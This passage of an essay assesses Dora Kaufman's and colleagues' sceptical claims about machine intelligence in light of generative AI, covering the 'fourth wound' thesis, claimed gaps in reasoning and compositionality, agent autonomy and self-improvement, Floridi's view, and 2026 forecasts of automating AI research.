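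The remaining dispute is over whether machines can work and improve without human direction. Such independence is a matter of degree. Choosing the number of layers in a network requires little, carrying out a long project requires more, and deciding what to research next requires more still. Kaufman expected machines to do at least the first of these. Calisi calls self-improvement without outside help impossible in principle. This is the easiest sceptical claim to refute, because one machine that designed a better successor by itself would disprove it if the successor then did the same.

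## How the arguments stand after generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same year Kaufman published *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial*. ChatGPT is generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code. The systems Kaufman described in 2018 and 2019 mostly made predictions in specific tasks, and she now calls that older kind "predictive AI". By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but Kaufman's view of what machines lack had changed far less than the technology.

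### Kaufman's first response to ChatGPT

Kaufman denies that AI is intelligent in two chapter titles of her 2022 book: "Artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics" and "Artificial intelligence is neither intelligent nor artificial". In other titles, she asks whether machines are intelligent and whether consciousness separates human intelligence from theirs.

Kaufman was not very impressed by ChatGPT at first. On 6 January 2023, five weeks after its release, she published a column in *Época Negócios* on the limitations of what she called the technological sensation of 2023. She and Santaella later cited the column to support their point that generative models were still inaccurate. In March she told Pesquisa FAPESP (2023), a Brazilian science magazine, that ChatGPT was not revolutionary, though the public saw it that way, possibly because nobody had offered such an interactive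 tool before.

The remark was fair about the technique, since a team at Google had published the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. But it was a poor guide to the next three years, because a familiar technique can produce new abilities when developers build larger models with it and train them differently.

### How a language model writes

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text. A token may be a word or part of one. Given "The cat slept on the", a model might assign a probability of 50 percent to "sofa", 30 percent to "bed" and 5 percent to "roof". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

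Santaella and Kaufman's explanation, taken from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is unclear about how the chatbot chooses words. They write that it chooses the top-ranked word and also that the same request can produce different essays, but a program that always took the top word would write the same essay every time. Chatbots usually draw at random from the likelier words, so their essays vary.

Predicting text can take considerable skill. For example, the most reliable way to predict what follows "348 × 27 =" is to multiply. Developers have also trained recent models by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, so these models do more than imitate what people would probably have written.

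### The fourth wound

Sigmund Freud argued in 1917 that science had dealt three blows to humanity's love of itself. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people descend from animals. Freud himself then suggested, through psychoanalysis, that people do not fully know or control their own minds. He thought people resisted such ideas more for emotional reasons than intellectual ones.

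In their 2024 article, submitted in April 2023, Santaella and Kaufman propose generative AI as the fourth blow. They build on the historian Bruce Mazlish, who argued in 1993 that people insist on a false gap between themselves and their machines, as they once did with animals. The thesis also explains why ChatGPT caused more of a stir than the image generators released earlier in 2022. The image generators mainly threatened artists and designers, but everybody uses language, and conversation had seemed unique to humans.

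In their article, Santaella and Kaufman write that ChatGPT regurgitates combinations of billions of human texts and lacks the common sense that comes from living. They also describe the applications of generative AI as simulations. These claims are in obvious tension with their view that people who confidently assert that AI is not intelligent are defending human pride and seldom say what they mean by intelligence. Kaufman herself had made that assertion in two chapter titles in 2022.

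The two positions are partly compatible. People can feel wounded by a machine that only seems to equal them, and Santaella and Kaufman do write about how people feel. But Freud's examples were discoveries, such as the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. If ChatGPT only simulates human ability, the fourth wound comes from a mistake, and people could heal it by learning how the program works. For the wound to be like the other three, the machine must have some of the ability that people thought was theirs alone.

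Their explanation of why people deny machine intelligence also cannot show whether the denial is true, because a person may deny it out of pride and still be right.

### Kaufman's essays of 2025 and 2026

Kaufman returned to the denial in an essay she wrote alone, published in *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special issue on AI from SSIR Brasil, the Brazilian edition of the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. The essay opens with a 1985 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who was asked whether a machine would ever think like people and be more intelligent than they are. He answered that machines would not think like people, just as aeroplanes do not fly like birds. Kaufman adds the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves no human player had made.

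Kaufman argues that AI finds statistical patterns but cannot know what they mean. Citing unnamed experts, she writes that the present danger is that people mistakenly believe AI surpasses human intelligence and so delegate critical decisions to it without thinking.

Feynman's comparison does not help Kaufman much here. If an aeroplane can outfly a bird without flapping its wings, a machine may outperform people without understanding things as they do, as AlphaGo did at Go. The warning about delegation is still good advice, because a system that is better on average can fail badly in a case nobody checked.

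In her columns for the newspaper *Valor Econômico*, Kaufman looks at what companies do with AI. In *Barreiras reais para a adoção plena da IA*, Kaufman (2026) writes that models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude predict words superbly but do not understand the world the words describe. She says they lack common sense, intentions and bodily experience, and do not generalise flexibly beyond their training. This list is close to the one she and Santaella drew from Yann LeCun in 2019. The systems have changed a great deal since then, so each item needs checking again.

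### Has learning from data become general?

Santaella and Kaufman report four abilities that participants in a Canadian debate series found lacking in ChatGPT: abstraction, reasoning, compositionality and factuality. Compositionality is the ability to understand language as a whole made of parts. Factuality here means taking in new facts one at a time, without retraining. Santaella and Kaufman also describe a 2020 test by Massimo Chiriatti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, failed at arithmetic with larger numbers and could not handle the question of how many feet fit in a shoe.

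The debate series dealt with a single new program, ChatGPT. Participants pointed to its serious errors on simple logical problems and its false or inconsistent statements. These errors reveal gaps in ChatGPT's abilities in its first months, but they do not prove that learning from data could never fill them. By February 2026 Kaufman's complaint about reasoning was narrower. She grants that the models perform impressively in specific tasks but objects that they cannot explain why things happen, which is a more demanding standard than solving a simple logical problem.

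Even the article's own evidence casts doubt on the claimed lack of compositionality. Santaella and Kaufman describe ChatGPT's texts as consistent in syntax, coherent in meaning and almost perfect in grammar. A program could hardly write such texts without handling how words combine, though it may still not grasp the whole as people do.

The argument about factuality holds in part. A model can use a new fact without retraining if it reads a news report while answering a question. But reading the report does not normally change the model's weights, so the fact is not stored permanently in the model. Kaufman's contrast with the brain, which keeps reshaping itself, still holds.

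In her 2025 essay Kaufman also writes that AI systems are restricted to purposes their developers define. That describes a face recogniser well but not a language model, because users bring it tasks that no developer listed in advance. This breadth gives some support to Davi Geiger's side of the dispute, but it does not mean that the systems are equally good at everything. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a program can check the answer, which is not possible for many other kinds of work.

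### Can machines work without human direction?

Yuval Noah Harari and two colleagues warned that AI was seizing the master key of civilisation by mastering language. In 2023 Santaella and Kaufman dismissed this warning as sensationalist, arguing that ChatGPT has no such autonomy because a person has to start it. An AI agent also needs a person to start it, but it can then carry out a long series of steps alone.

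People did much of the work when using the generative systems of 2022. Santaella and Kaufman give the example of Jason Allen, who used the generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a Colorado competition for digitally manipulated images. He needed more than 80 hours and 900 versions to perfect it.

An agent that can do such a job alone is more independent than Midjourney was, but somebody still chose the job for it, and deciding which project is worth starting takes more independence than finishing one.

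Calisi's claim that self-improvement is impossible without outside help still stands, but only in its strictest form. Machines now do part of the work of building their successors, but none has yet done all of it and produced a successor that did the same.

Kaufman's recent evidence on independence comes from ordinary companies. In February 2026 she cited a November 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88 percent of organisations used AI in some function, but about two thirds were still experimenting or running pilots. She attributes this partly to the technology's unreliability and partly to managers who install AI like ordinary software and leave the work unchanged. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what machines can do.

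Kaufman (2026), in *A IA não está entregando produtividade*, addresses the other sense of *suplantar*, whether machines will take people's place. She argues that AI mostly replaces tasks and seldom whole jobs. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose view she follows, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only 0.5 to 1 percent to economic output over a decade. Goldman Sachs had projected gains of 1.5 percent a year, partly by assuming that many displaced workers would find other jobs, which Kaufman doubts. Acemoglu's estimate depends on how many tasks machines can do at a reasonable cost, so it will be out of date if that number grows quickly.

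Kaufman also cites research by Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues, who found three ways of working with AI. "Centaurs" keep control and use AI selectively. "Cyborgs" set the direction and leave the execution to AI, questioning it as they go. "Self-automators" hand over control broadly. Kaufman reports that the centaur approach is recommended for balancing efficiency and human control. The self-automators' willingness to hand over so much is not evidence that AI does the work well.

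Kaufman (2026) also writes in *Liderança na era da IA* that AI requires permanent human supervision, because its results are probabilistic and companies must keep to their goals, ethical standards and the law. This is a claim about what people should do. More capable agents may strengthen it, because an agent that takes many steps alone can go further wrong before anyone notices.

### What performance can show about understanding

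Luciano Floridi, who now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale University, still holds that AI is not intelligent. In *No debemos intentar frenar la IA*, Fontevecchia (2026) summarises his view that AI is agency, in that it acts and produces effects, but understands nothing. Floridi also regards the digital revolution as the fourth to move human beings from the centre, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. He thus accepts the blow to human pride but still denies that machines are intelligent, which makes him a good counterexample to Santaella and Kaufman's diagnosis.

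In *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), an interview IHU published on 3 December, Floridi considers the change that AI represents "surprising" but still insists that people should not call it intelligence.

Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof, give this view some support. Nobody thinks they understand the mathematics, so a machine can do correctly what a person would need understanding to do. But checking a proof follows fixed rules, while finding one means choosing among endless possible steps with no rule that picks the right one. If understanding means being able to use ideas correctly in new situations, then finding proofs is much better evidence of it than checking them, and current models understand a good deal.

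Floridi can reply that this definition only describes more agency. If understanding also requires that words mean something to the system itself, or that it has experiences, then its answers cannot show whether it understands, because a system without any inner grasp might give the same ones. No test has settled whether machines understand in this sense. However, this stronger definition no longer predicts any task at which machines must fail, so it gives no reason to expect that people will continue to outperform them.

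Kaufman's version is riskier because she predicts failures. In February 2026 she wrote that AI answers from historical patterns and cannot reason about cause and effect. One of her examples is a manager who asks how a 10 percent price cut would affect the margin. If a product costs 70 to make and sells for 100, a current language model can work out that the cut reduces the margin from 30 to 20, so the company must sell 50 percent more to earn the same profit.

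It is hard to estimate how many more customers would buy. Past sales may mislead, since a shop that always cuts prices in December can't easily separate the effect of the discount from that of Christmas. A trial in a few shops would help, but a human manager would need one too. Kaufman is right that correlations alone do not answer such questions, but a system trained on correlations may still be able to explain the problem or propose the trial.

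Her point about bodily experience is stronger. Language models still learn about falling objects from text, without physical experience, and their success in mathematics is little evidence about this limit. Kaufman describes "world models", systems meant to learn how the world works by observing it, as a child does, and asks whose common sense they would learn.

Floridi also calls the theory of an AI apocalypse a sum of misinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. But by his own account, AI can act effectively without understanding anything, and such a system could do a lot of damage. Bostrom's argument does not require AI to understand anything in Floridi's sense.

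### Current forecasts

"Q3.5 Timelines Update" (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gives one of the shortest timelines among serious forecasts. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The slowdown condition partly addresses Furtado and Evangelista's complaint that people seldom ask whether general AI is inevitable.

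The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same median date for an even chance of a machine that could do *most* professions. Full automation is a stricter standard, so Erdil, a relative sceptic in 2026, was more optimistic about the technology than the typical survey respondent had been.

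Past forecasting errors give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had expected too little, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) even less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But Todd's results cover a short period and mostly concern things people can count, such as test scores and revenue, which differ in kind from an event like replacing the best researchers.

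The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The accuracy of its predicted dates depends largely on whether AI keeps speeding up research once the easier tasks are done.
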